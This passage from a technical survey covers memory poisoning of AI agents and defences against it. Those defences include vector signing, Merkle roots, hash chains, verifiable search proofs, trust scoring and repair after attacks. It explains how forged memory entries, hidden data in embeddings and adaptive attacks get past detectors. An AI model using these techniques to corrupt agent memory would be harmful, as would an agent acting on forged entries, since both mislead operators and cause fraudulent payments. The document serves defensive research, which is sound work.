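$$(x,y)\mapsto(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\;x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta)$$

Rotating a vector does not change its length, and applying the same rotation to every vector also preserves the angles between them. With or without small rotations, search ranked the right passage first for 82.8% of 204 paraphrased questions, so ordinary quality monitoring would not have revealed the change. The detectors did no better than guessing on four other embedding models, or on two larger collections with about 27,000 passages between them.

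Small rotations of real embeddings seem to escape detection mainly because they hardly move the vectors. According to *VectorSmuggle*, rotations escape because they preserve the statistics that such detectors learn. That is true of the random vectors in one of its tests, which are distributed evenly in every direction. The detectors never scored above 0.53 on those vectors, even when rotation had reduced the cosine to 0.68. But real embeddings are concentrated in particular regions, and a large rotation moves them out. When the insider hid 256 bytes in each real vector, the better detector scored between 0.86 and 0.92, and at 512 bytes its score was perfect.

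Such a small movement would rarely change which record ranks first, so it is of little use to someone who wants to corrupt an agent's memory. That attacker has to move a vector much further, but can place it among ordinary vectors. The test note's new vector lies where genuine texts about refunds would lie, so a detector of unusual vectors is not especially likely to flag it.

An attacker who knows the detector can also optimize against it. One detector scored 1.00 on random noise but 0.00 on changes that were limited to the same size and chosen to fool it, while the cosine stayed at 0.999. A cosine that high suggests that the changes mainly altered the vectors' lengths, which an operator could undo by rescaling every vector to length 1. Even so, *VectorSmuggle* reasonably concludes that these detectors can be a first filter but not the main protection.

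### How VectorPin signs a record

*VectorSmuggle* proposes signatures instead. Its author, Jascha Wanger, develops VectorPin, a protocol that attaches a signed statement, or pin, to each record. The ingestion service creates the pin as follows:

1. It embeds the text as usual.
2. It computes one hash of the text and another of the vector, using a fixed number format so that different programs get the same result.
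3. It writes both hashes into a short header, together with the name of the embedding model, the number of dimensions and the time. It can add a hash of the model's weights and other fields of its own.
4. It signs the header with its secret key and stores the pin in the record's metadata.

A program that later reads the record needs only the public key. It makes the checks in this order:

| Check | Failure it reports | Possible cause |
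|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | Unsupported version | Outdated software |
| Signing key is on the list of accepted keys | Unknown key | A stranger signed the record |
| Signature matches the header | Invalid signature | Someone forged or edited the pin |
| Text matches its hash | Source mismatch | Someone changed the text, or updated it without signing again |
| Vector matches its hash and stated size | Vector tampered, or wrong shape | Someone moved or replaced the vector |
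| Model is the expected one | Model mismatch | The vector came from another model |

Reporting each type of failure separately lets an operator respond differently to each. A source mismatch may come from a careless update, while an invalid signature is more likely to mean an attack. *VectorSmuggle* recommends removing any failing record from retrieval and importing it again from its source.

The last three checks run only if the calling program supplies the text, the vector or the expected model. *VectorSmuggle* suggests that a program could check only the signature when it retrieves a record and leave the full comparison to an audit, perhaps nightly or hourly. In the refund example, the attacker overwrites the test note's vector but leaves its pin alone, so the signature is still valid and the agent may approve the refund before the next audit. For memories that can lead to payments, the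 agent's software should fetch the stored vector and compare its hash before the model reads the text. Hashing a vector takes far less work than embedding a text.

The listed failures don't include a missing pin, so the operator has to explicitly reject records without one, or an attacker could leave the pin out. The pin also doesn't cover a record's other metadata unless the ingestion service copies it into the signed fields. Otherwise, an attacker could give an expired rule a new date or move a note to another customer's number.

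Even the smallest change to a vector produces a different hash, so VectorPin needs no tolerance for small differences. Its pins also stay valid after a provider withdraws a model. But the database must return exactly the numbers it received. Product quantization would make every genuine record fail verification. Rescaling vectors on arrival would do the same, unless the operator signs the rescaled version.

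A pin also doesn't show that the vector was correct when the service signed it, but recomputing the embedding does, so the two methods complement each other. *VectorSmuggle* reports no experiments that attack VectorPin and bases its claims of protection on the design. The reasoning is sound for changes made after signing, as long as the key stays secret and the software makes the relevant checks.

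### Four hard cases for signatures

If someone deletes the approval rule, its pin is deleted too. Every remaining record still passes the check, including the test note if the shop once signed it.

An attacker can replace a current entry with an older signed one. Suppose last year's limit was €1,000 and the shop signed that rule too. If the attacker kept a copy and restores it, the text, vector and signature all match. The pin contains a signed time, but an old date doesn't show that the rule was ever replaced, since many rules still in force are old.

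The test note may be legitimate, with a valid pin, in a collection that developers use for testing. An attacker can copy the whole record unchanged into the live collection. VectorPin reserves optional fields for the record, collection and tenant. These would prevent the attack if the ingestion service filled them in and the reading program checked them against the record's actual location. Wanger is considering making them standard fields, because developers often get optional safeguards wrong.

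An attacker who controls the ingestion service can pair any text with any vector and sign the result. A key management service can prevent the attacker from copying the secret key by keeping it inside its hardware, but it will still sign whatever the ingestion service submits until someone notices the attack.

The signer chooses the time in each pin, so an attacker with the key can backdate false pins, and the operator can't rely on the times to tell them from genuine ones. Removing the key from the list of accepted keys invalidates every pin made with it, including the genuine ones, so the operator has to check those records some other way and sign them again. The key management service's log of signing requests would help to identify the false pins, if the attacker cannot edit it.

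The shop can limit the damage by using separate keys for rules and customer notes. VectorPin checks only that a key is on the accepted list, so the agent's software would need a separate list for each kind of memory. Someone who took over the memory writer could then sign false notes but not a false refund rule.

### One signed value for the whole store

A Merkle tree can detect deletions and restored entries because its single root value depends on every record. Take a store with four records: the approval rule, a delivery rule, a returns rule and the opening hours. The operator hashes each complete record, including its identifier, text, vector and metadata, to get *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator then hashes these values in pairs:

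$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,|\,h_4),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12}\,|\,h_{34})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the bar means that one value follows the other. Finally, the operator signs the root.

If someone deletes the approval rule, the tree has three records and a different root. Restoring last year's rule changes *h*₁, which changes *h*₁₂ and then the root. Copying in a test note adds a fifth record, which also changes the root.

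To prove that the approval rule is in the store, the database sends the rule with *h*₂ and *h*₃₄. The reader hashes the rule, combines that hash with the two values, and compares the result with the signed root. In a store with a million records, a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Such a proof covers only one record, so it does not show that the others are still there. An attacker who deleted the approval rule but kept *h*₁ could still prove that the delivery rule belongs to the original tree. Detecting the deletion requires recomputing the root from all the records.

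The agent's software also has to know which root is the latest. An attacker who copied the entire store and its signed root last year could restore both. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid, but the agent would be working with last year's entries. The operator therefore has to keep the latest root, with a version number, where anyone or anything with write access to the database can't change it. This could be a separate account with its own administrators or a public log that accepts only additions. The agent's software reads the latest root from there and rejects any store that doesn't match it.

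| Case | Pin alone | Pin with record and collection checked | Signed root, latest version kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule deleted | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Last year's rule restored | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Test note copied to the live collection | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Compromised ingestion service signs a false rule | Misses | Misses | Misses if the service also signs roots |

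In the last case, it helps to have a separate program sign the roots and reject certain changes, such as deleting a rule without a second person's approval. The program still can't determine whether a new rule is true.

The same method works for a knowledge graph, with triples in place of records. If the operator sorts the triples before building the tree, the database can also prove that a triple is absent. In the supplier graph, an agent may need to confirm that there is no payment hold on Marlow Plastics. The database sends the two triples that the hold would fall between, with their proofs. If the proofs show that these triples are next to each other in the tree, the version the operator signed contains no hold.

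### Chaining an agent's log

An agent's log of its own work normally grows only at the end, so it can use a simpler structure called a hash chain. Each link covers the new entry and the link before it:

$$c_i=H(c_{i-1}\,|\,\text{entry}_i)$$

The latest link therefore depends on the whole log. Suppose an attacker wants the invoice agent to find a note that it verified a new bank account last Tuesday. Inserting the note among Tuesday's entries changes every link after it. The attacker can recompute those links, so the agent's software has to keep a copy of the latest one outside the database, as with a Merkle root. The attacker could instead add the note at the end with Tuesday's date, but it would then appear after today's entries. If the software also signs each link, someone who can only write to the database cannot extend the chain.

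A chain wouldn't have stopped the attack as Karamchandani and colleagues ran it. They added the forged entries through the agent's own write functions, so the software would have chained and signed them like any others. For a payment, the verification service should sign a result that names the account and the date, and the agent should check for that signature. An attacker who controls only the agent's memory then cannot produce a valid result.

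Chains and trees also have to allow for customers asking the shop to erase their data. If the chain covers a hash of each text instead of the text, the shop can delete the text and keep the hash. It should add a random value to each text before hashing and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short note and check the guess against the hash.

### Proofs of correct search

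A server can hold every genuine record and still omit the approval rule from its search results. This matters if the shop rents its vector database from a provider it doesn't fully trust. The provider might end searches early to save computing time, or an attacker on the provider's server might suppress a record.

*Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple solution for graph-based indexes, in which each vector has links to some of its neighbours. A search begins at a fixed entry point and keeps following links to vectors closer to the question. The data owner builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a record's identifier, vector and links, and signs the root. For every question, the server sends the results, all the records it visited and the hashes needed to check them. The client confirms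 that these match the root and then repeats the search. It rejects the answer if the results differ or if its own search needs a record that the server didn't send.

In a test with 999,000 vectors of 3,072 dimensions, the proof for one query was 77.61 MB. Raw vectors made up 93.1% of that, or roughly 5,900 vectors if each number takes four bytes. Sending the data took 72.8% of the total time.

Zhou and colleagues' own scheme, VIDA, avoids sending most of the vectors. The squared distance between a stored vector *x* and a question *q* depends on only three numbers:

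$$\lVert x-q\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot q$$

The client knows the length of *q*, and the data owner records the length of *x* in the tree, so the server only has to prove the inner product *x* · *q*. The tree also holds a commitment to each vector, which is a short value that fixes the vector without revealing it. The server proves that the committed vector gives the claimed inner product.

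A separate proof for each of several thousand vectors would be slow, so VIDA combines them. After the server fixes all the claimed products, hashing them together with the commitments gives a number *r*. The server multiplies the vectors by successive powers of *r*, adds them up and proves a single inner product for the sum. A false claim would almost certainly make the sum wrong, because the server could not know *r* when it made the claim. Combining the proofs cut the total time by 91.9% on average.

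VIDA also arranges the Merkle tree to follow the links in the index, so records visited in the same search share more of their proof. This saved another 46.0%. A further version uses compressed vectors to rule out distant candidates without proving their exact distances.

Zhou and colleagues compared VIDA with ANNProof, an earlier scheme that sends raw vectors. The table shows how long each took, from sending the question to finishing the check, on the same 3,072-dimensional collection. "Compressed" refers to the versions that use compressed vectors.

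| Scheme | 400 results, 300 Mbps connection | Default settings, 40 Mbps connection |
|---|---|---|
| ANNProof | 6.1 s | 16.7 s |
| ANNProof, compressed | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| VIDA | – | 0.63 s |
| VIDA, compressed | 0.52 s | 0.82 s |

VIDA's proof was at most about 3 MB, since a 40 Mbps connection can't deliver more than that in 0.63 seconds. The client's computation ran on a server with two 28-core processors, so a small device would need longer.

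VIDA assumes that the data owner is honest. If someone used a stolen database key to change the provider's copy, VIDA would detect the change because the altered records would no longer match the signed root. It would not detect tampering by someone who had taken over the owner's own process for building and signing the index. VIDA also proves only that the server followed the agreed method, so the proof is valid even when approximate search misses the closest record, as it sometimes does.

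### Proofs that reveal nothing about the store

The client in VIDA learns which records the search visited and how they are linked. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for services that can't disclose this, such as paid archives of patents or financial news. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it.

The operator first publishes a commitment to a snapshot of the store, consisting of a Merkle root and a hash of the tables used to compress the vectors. The snapshot divides the vectors into lists, each around a central point, and pads every list to the same length. A search finds the central points nearest to the question, scores the compressed vectors in those lists and returns the best ones. The user gets the results immediately, and the operator has to produce a proof only if the user challenges them.

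Sorting inside such a proof takes a lot of computation, so V3DB sorts outside it. The proof then shows that the sorted list contains the same items as the original, that the top results are in order and that no remaining item is closer to the query than the last of those results. In the largest test, this and a similar shortcut for table lookups cut the proving time from 527 to 24 seconds.

The tests ran on a server with 256 processor cores and 1 TiB of memory. The proof sizes and memory use in the table come from the two tests that measured them.

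| Snapshot | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,192 vectors, 128 dimensions | 0.79 s | 7.6 ms | 144 kB | 11 GiB |
| Up to 65,536 vectors, 256 dimensions | 24 s | 11 ms | 249 kB | 447 GiB |
| One million vectors, 128 dimensions | 5.8–29 s | – | – | – |
| One million vectors, 960 dimensions | 12–264 s | – | – | – |

The search settings affect the proving time more than the number of vectors does, so a million vectors could take less time than 65,536. Settings that shorten the proving time also make the search less accurate. On the 960-dimensional collection, the settings that Qiu and colleagues chose for efficient proofs put the closest vector among the first 100 results for only 42% of questions, compared with 52% for the more accurate settings. An operator could therefore prove that a search was run correctly even though it missed the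 approval rule.

In VIDA, an honest owner signs the data before the provider receives them, whereas in V3DB the commitment is published by the same operator that users distrust. V3DB's proof ties an answer to a particular snapshot but does not show who wrote the snapshot's entries, and other systems must establish which snapshot is current.

### A memory that changes every minute

Updating a Merkle root takes little computation. When one record in a database of a million changes, the operator recomputes about 20 hashes above it in the tree, signs the new root and stores it outside the database. An ordinary server could easily do this every minute.

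Search proofs are harder to keep up to date. V3DB's operator must rebuild the lists and publish a new commitment after each update. With the settings chosen for efficient proofs, building the index took 39 seconds for the million 128-dimensional vectors, nearly five minutes for the 960-dimensional ones and 11 minutes for 8.8 million text passages. At those speeds, the operator could not rebuild the index for either of the two larger collections every minute. VIDA took 5.5 times as long as comparable schemes to build its index, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a one-time step. Adding a record also changes its neighbours' links, which changes many hashes in the tree.

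An agent with a small private memory doesn't need a search proof. A thousand vectors with 1,024 dimensions take up about 4 MB. The agent's software can download all of them with their texts, confirm that they match the latest signed version by recomputing the root and comparing it with the latest one, and run the search itself. With 3,072-dimensional vectors, a store of fewer than about 6,300 records takes less data to download than the simple scheme's 77.61 MB proof.

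For a larger memory, an operator could separate entries that change slowly from those that change quickly. The shop might put its rules in a snapshot that it rebuilds every night and searches with proofs, while the agent's software downloads and checks all of the day's new notes. An urgent rule change would go with the new notes until the next rebuild, and the software would have to give it priority over the version in the snapshot.

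Proofs on demand also suit actions that can wait. A customer won't mind if a €900 refund takes another half minute, but would notice that delay before every chat reply, so the agent could request a V3DB proof only before it pays. An operator who also wants to answer later challenges has to be able to reconstruct each old snapshot for as long as someone may dispute an answer, and one snapshot a minute adds up to 1,440 a day.

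## Finding corrupted memories and restoring a clean state

Integrity checks do not catch a false note that the agent's own software wrote and signed, and detecting an altered record does not undo actions the agent has already taken based on it. When prevention fails, the operator can screen entries before the model reads them and repair the store afterwards.

### Scoring entries by trust

A trust score is a number attached to each memory that indicates how far the agent should rely on it. Sunil and colleagues built a defence around such scores for the medical agent they had attacked. It works in four steps:

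1. A guard scans each incoming question for suspicious phrases and, if in doubt, asks a language model to judge it.
2. The guard checks the agent's answer for dangerous code and for relevance. Each failed check lowers the score.
3. Before storing the exchange, the memory layer compares the answer with the dataset's correct one and looks for known poisoning phrases. It stores only exchanges with a high enough score.
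4. At retrieval, the software lowers the scores of older entries, drops those below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

The test used 101 poison queries that told the agent to use one patient's data in place of another's. Two runs used the default settings with different models, and in each run the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
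|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23, with scores up to 0.4 | 69, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Stored | 0 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |
| Poison among the stored memories | – | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the filter behaved as if its threshold were too strict. Only two poison queries reached the memory layer, so most of the 23 rejected memories were apparently harmless, and the agent learned nothing. The filter's threshold seemed too loose with Gemini, where two thirds of the stored memories were poison and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

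Sunil and colleagues conclude that operators must calibrate the threshold carefully, but the two runs compare models rather than thresholds. In the Gemini run, no score fell between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have produced the same memory. No threshold could have separated the 54 poison entries from the 28 harmless ones, because all 82 had the same score. The scores also depended partly on the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent would not have.

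Lowering the scores of old entries can do harm too. Suppose an entry's score halves every 30 days:

$$t_{\text{now}}=t_{\text{start}}\times 2^{-\text{age}/30}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the shop's genuine refund rule would drop out of the results after a month, while a false note from yesterday would still score 0.98. Decay suits facts that go out of date, such as a delivery address. An operator should exempt rules from decay or renew their scores from the source documents. The operator should also keep scores and dates where an attacker who can write to the memories can't edit them.

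*MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating each record's score and its links to conflicting records. On ordinary tasks, without attacks, the system raised task success by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points over the strongest earlier memory method. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for signs of coordinated attacks in the metadata of retrieved entries, including attacks by a compromised internal writer. Their approach would be weaker against an attacker who can also choose the metadata.

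Some operators have a language model inspect entries for signs of poisoning. *MemMorph* (2026) reports tests in which such an auditor cut an attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, more than two other filters did, but the attack still worked on over half the tasks. The false records were fluent and read like real experience, so the auditor had few signs to detect.

### Comparing several memories

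A false record may look reasonable by itself but lead to a different decision from the records retrieved with it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference as the basis for a defence. Suppose the invoice agent retrieves four memories about paying a supplier. A-MemGuard has the model work out separately what each memory implies for the current invoice. If three lead to "verify the new account, then pay" and one leads to "pay now", it discards the odd one out and saves that reasoning as a lesson in a second store. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the agent's plan with the saved lessons and prompts the agent to reconsider if the plan resembles one.

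Wei and colleagues tested this defence against AgentPoison, the attack that uses a trigger phrase to make an agent retrieve forged examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after adding the defence. An attack succeeds at the retrieval stage if forged records reach the agent, and at the end of the task if the task goes wrong as the attacker intended.

| Model and retriever | Health records, retrieval | Health records, end of task | Question answering, end of task |
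|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 36.0 → 23.3 |
| Llama 3, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 48.1 → 42.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 12.8 | 28.2 → 18.0 |
| Llama 3, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6.4 | 53.8 → 34.4 |

The reduction of over 95% in attack success reported in the A-MemGuard paper's summary applies to the retrieval stage on the health-records agent. By the end of the task, the reduction was 64% to 94% on that agent and only 11% to 36% on question answering, where some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes. In one configuration, the defence also lowered the health-records agent's accuracy on harmless tasks from 83.0% to 71.3%, although the three rival defences lowered it more.

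Comparing memories works better when the agent retrieves more of them. On the health-records agent, the attack still succeeded in 42% of cases when the agent retrieved two memories, but in only 4% when it retrieved eight. If the agent retrieves just one, there is nothing to compare it with, so the adapted version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. The shop's refund rule could easily be the only record on its subject.

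Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is genuine and that the attacker can't overwrite existing entries. Neither assumption holds against an attacker with full write access, and FARMA's forged log entries defeated A-MemGuard by outnumbering the genuine ones. A-MemGuard might then even save the correct procedure as a lesson in what to avoid, though nobody seems to have tested this. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure in another defence that learns from attacks. After a real attack, the defence generated a policy that blocked the attack but caused a lasting loss of service.

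FARMA is the closest thing to a test of A-MemGuard against an attacker who exploits how it works. Results for other defences suggest that such tests matter. *Hidden in Memory* reports that, with carefully optimized warnings in the prompt, one model stored false memories 6.2% of the time, but this rose to 64.6% when the attack adapted to the defence. On another model, the rate rose from 0.4% to 21.8%. These attackers planted false memories through documents rather than through the database.

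### A false record that outlives its deletion

Suppose the operator does find a false record and deletes it. The agent may already have copied its content elsewhere, as in this week in the life of the invoice agent:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The memory correctly links Marlow Pumps to account 11. |
| 1 | An attacker with a stolen key inserts a note: "Marlow Pumps has moved to account 22. Verified." |
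| 3 | The agent condenses its notes into a summary: "Marlow Pumps: deliveries on time, account 22 verified." |
| 5 | The operator finds the false note and deletes it. |
| 6 | An invoice arrives. The agent retrieves the summary and pays account 22. |

Integrity checks don't flag the summary, because the agent wrote it itself. A backup helps only if the operator picks the right one:

| Backup from the end of | False note | False summary | Genuine notes lost |
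|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Absent | Absent | Days 1 to 5 |
| Day 2 | Present | Absent | Days 3 to 5 |
| Day 4 | Present | Present | Day 5 |
| Day 5 | Absent | Present | None |

Only the oldest backup is clean, and restoring it loses more genuine notes than restoring a later one would. To choose it, the operator has to know that the attack began on day 1. Restoring a backup also doesn't recover the lost money.

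In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often derived content survives after its source is deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated. They made such changes to source items in records of agents' work, then ran six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, with their normal update rules. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and more than 92% of its later actions still used invalid information. These were ordinary changes rather than attacks, but a summary of a false note survives the note's removal in the same way.

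Their own method, MEMOREPAIR, first withdraws the source and everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and returns only items that pass validation. With complete records of which item came from which, it left no affected items available, as expected from a method that withdraws every item it can trace. But after deletions, it could rebuild only 22.4% of the repairable items in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other.

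The result also depends heavily on complete records. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed some of the links between items and measured the share of affected items that stayed available:

| Links missing | Affected items still available | $1-(1-p)^{19}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column, calculated here for comparison, shows how often the search would fail if tracing an item back to its source required 19 links and each was missing with probability *p*. The results are about the same as the measured rates. The real cascades vary in size and shape, but the fit suggests that a small gap in the records matters so much because one missing link hides everything beyond it.

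### What the log has to contain

Tracing the damage from the note of day 1 requires three kinds of information:

| Logged for each event | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The credential, time, and old and new content of every write | What else did the thief insert, change or delete? |
| The memories retrieved for each new entry | Which entries, such as the summary, draw on the false note? |
| The agent's actions and the memories it had read | Which payments did the note or the summary influence? |

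A log that keeps the old content of each changed memory lets the operator reverse an edit, for example by changing "€5,000" back to "€500". The log must also cover many sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a false memory looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

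The agent's software can record what the agent retrieved and did, but a thief who writes directly to the database bypasses that software, so the database needs its own log of writes. Comparing the two logs can also reveal an attack, because the note from day 1 would appear in the database's log with no matching event in the agent's.

A log of the memories an agent retrieved before writing a new entry can include memories that didn't influence it. If the agent reads five memories before writing each summary, treating all five as sources will flag many harmless summaries as corrupted. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) weight each link by how much the retrieved entry influenced the new one, and follow only the strong links. Their guarantee fails if a true link gets too low a weight. Tracing is even harder when a system obscures where its memories came from, which *Probing Stability-Plasticity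 Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) notes often happens in systems that aggressively merge or rewrite them.

Many agents probably lack such records. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, who runs the memory company Vectorize, says investigators mostly need to know whether a poisoned memory came from a connected server, a tool's response or an insider. He adds that even access control for agent memory falls short of what businesses expect for other data.

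### Keeping logs and snapshots out of reach

An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence, so the database should send each event to a separate service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. The service's credentials should not be stored on the database server, and the database administrator should not also administer the log. A hash chain can reveal whether someone has rewritten the log.

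Snapshots need the same separation, since someone with a key to the live database can sometimes delete them, as in Qdrant. They also have to go back to before the attack. If the operator keeps 30 daily copies and discovers the attack after 40 days, every copy contains the false note. Keeping a few monthly copies as well covers a longer period without much extra storage.

With a snapshot and a log, the operator can avoid most of the loss in the backup table:

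1. Replace the stolen key and close the route the attacker used.
2. Copy the damaged store for investigation.
3. Restore the snapshot from day 0 into a separate database.
4. Repeat the logged writes from days 1 to 5, leaving out those made with the stolen key and anything derived from them.
5. Test the result with questions about suppliers and payments, then connect the agent to it.

If the agent's software used the same key for its own writes, the operator can't tell genuine entries from false ones by the key alone and has to compare the two logs.

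These measures are based on long experience with ordinary databases. None of the experiments described here tests how much separate credentials, log retention or a snapshot schedule improve recovery of an agent's memory.

### Quarantine and selective replay

Quarantine removes a suspect entry from retrieval but keeps it for investigation, so the operator can restore it if it proves genuine. Selective replay then reruns only the agent's steps that depended on the bad entry. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested this approach on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. Each repair method received the failed run and a list of the faulty memories. "Problem returned" is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory. "Lasting repairs", calculated here from the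 other two figures, is the share of all cases that were repaired and did not fail again.

| Method | Answer repaired | Problem returned | Lasting repairs | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
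| Selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Same plan, but replay every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective replay repaired the most answers, but slightly more repairs lasted when a language model chose them. Replaying everything produced the highest number of lasting repairs, at four times the cost of selective replay. For an agent that makes payments, the 24 model calls for a full replay cost little compared with a second fraudulent transfer. In a harder test with 50 tasks, most of which had several faulty memories, selective replay repaired 68.0% of answers, and the problem returned in 5.9% of those. All these figures come from single runs.

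The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up summaries. Of 143 derived memories that might have needed repair in the main test, the method kept 141 because they had some independent support, and it quarantined none. The method counts one unaffected source as support, even if that source backs only part of the content. It would probably keep the summary of day 3 because a genuine delivery note supports "deliveries on time", even though only the false note supports account 22. An operator should check each claim in a summary separately or rebuild the summary from clean notes.

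*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. When someone withdraws a record, the system revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines every summary until it can be rebuilt. It marks reversible actions for correction and lists irreversible ones as damage already done outside the system. In the timeline, the day 6 payment would go on that list, and a person would still have to call the bank.

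### Losing good memories or keeping bad ones

A strict clean-up deletes genuine memories, and a lenient one leaves false ones behind. PurgeBench, a benchmark that *memorywire* (2026) uses, combines both errors in one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

Here *E* is the share of bad entries removed, *U* the share of useful memory kept, and *R* resistance to the bad content returning. Doing nothing makes *E* zero and erasing everything makes *U* zero, so both score zero. On 30 planted entries, the content detectors of OWASP Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036, because they look for suspicious instructions and leaked secrets rather than plausible falsehoods. Records of where each entry came from helped recovery most. Memorywire, which keeps such records, has the same developers as the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

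*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair their own memories after attacks through normal inputs. It covered 310 cases in each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When the poison had reached memory, agents removed it and kept every good memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of cases.

How strict to be depends on what each error costs. If an entry is false with probability *p*, keeping it costs *pH* on average, where *H* is the harm from acting on it. Quarantining it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, where *B* is the cost of doing without a true entry. Quarantine is therefore the cheaper choice when

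$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

The limit is about 1.1% for a note that could release a €900 payment, if doing without the note means making a phone call to the supplier that costs €10. It is 50% for a note about a customer's preferred language, where either mistake does about the same harm. The probabilities will be rough, and a model's trust score is a poor substitute for them, as the Gemini run showed. But even a rough estimate supports quarantining every payment note written during the attack while leaving most language preferences alone. If the source documents for the rules are intact, the operator can delete all the rules and import them again without estimating probabilities.
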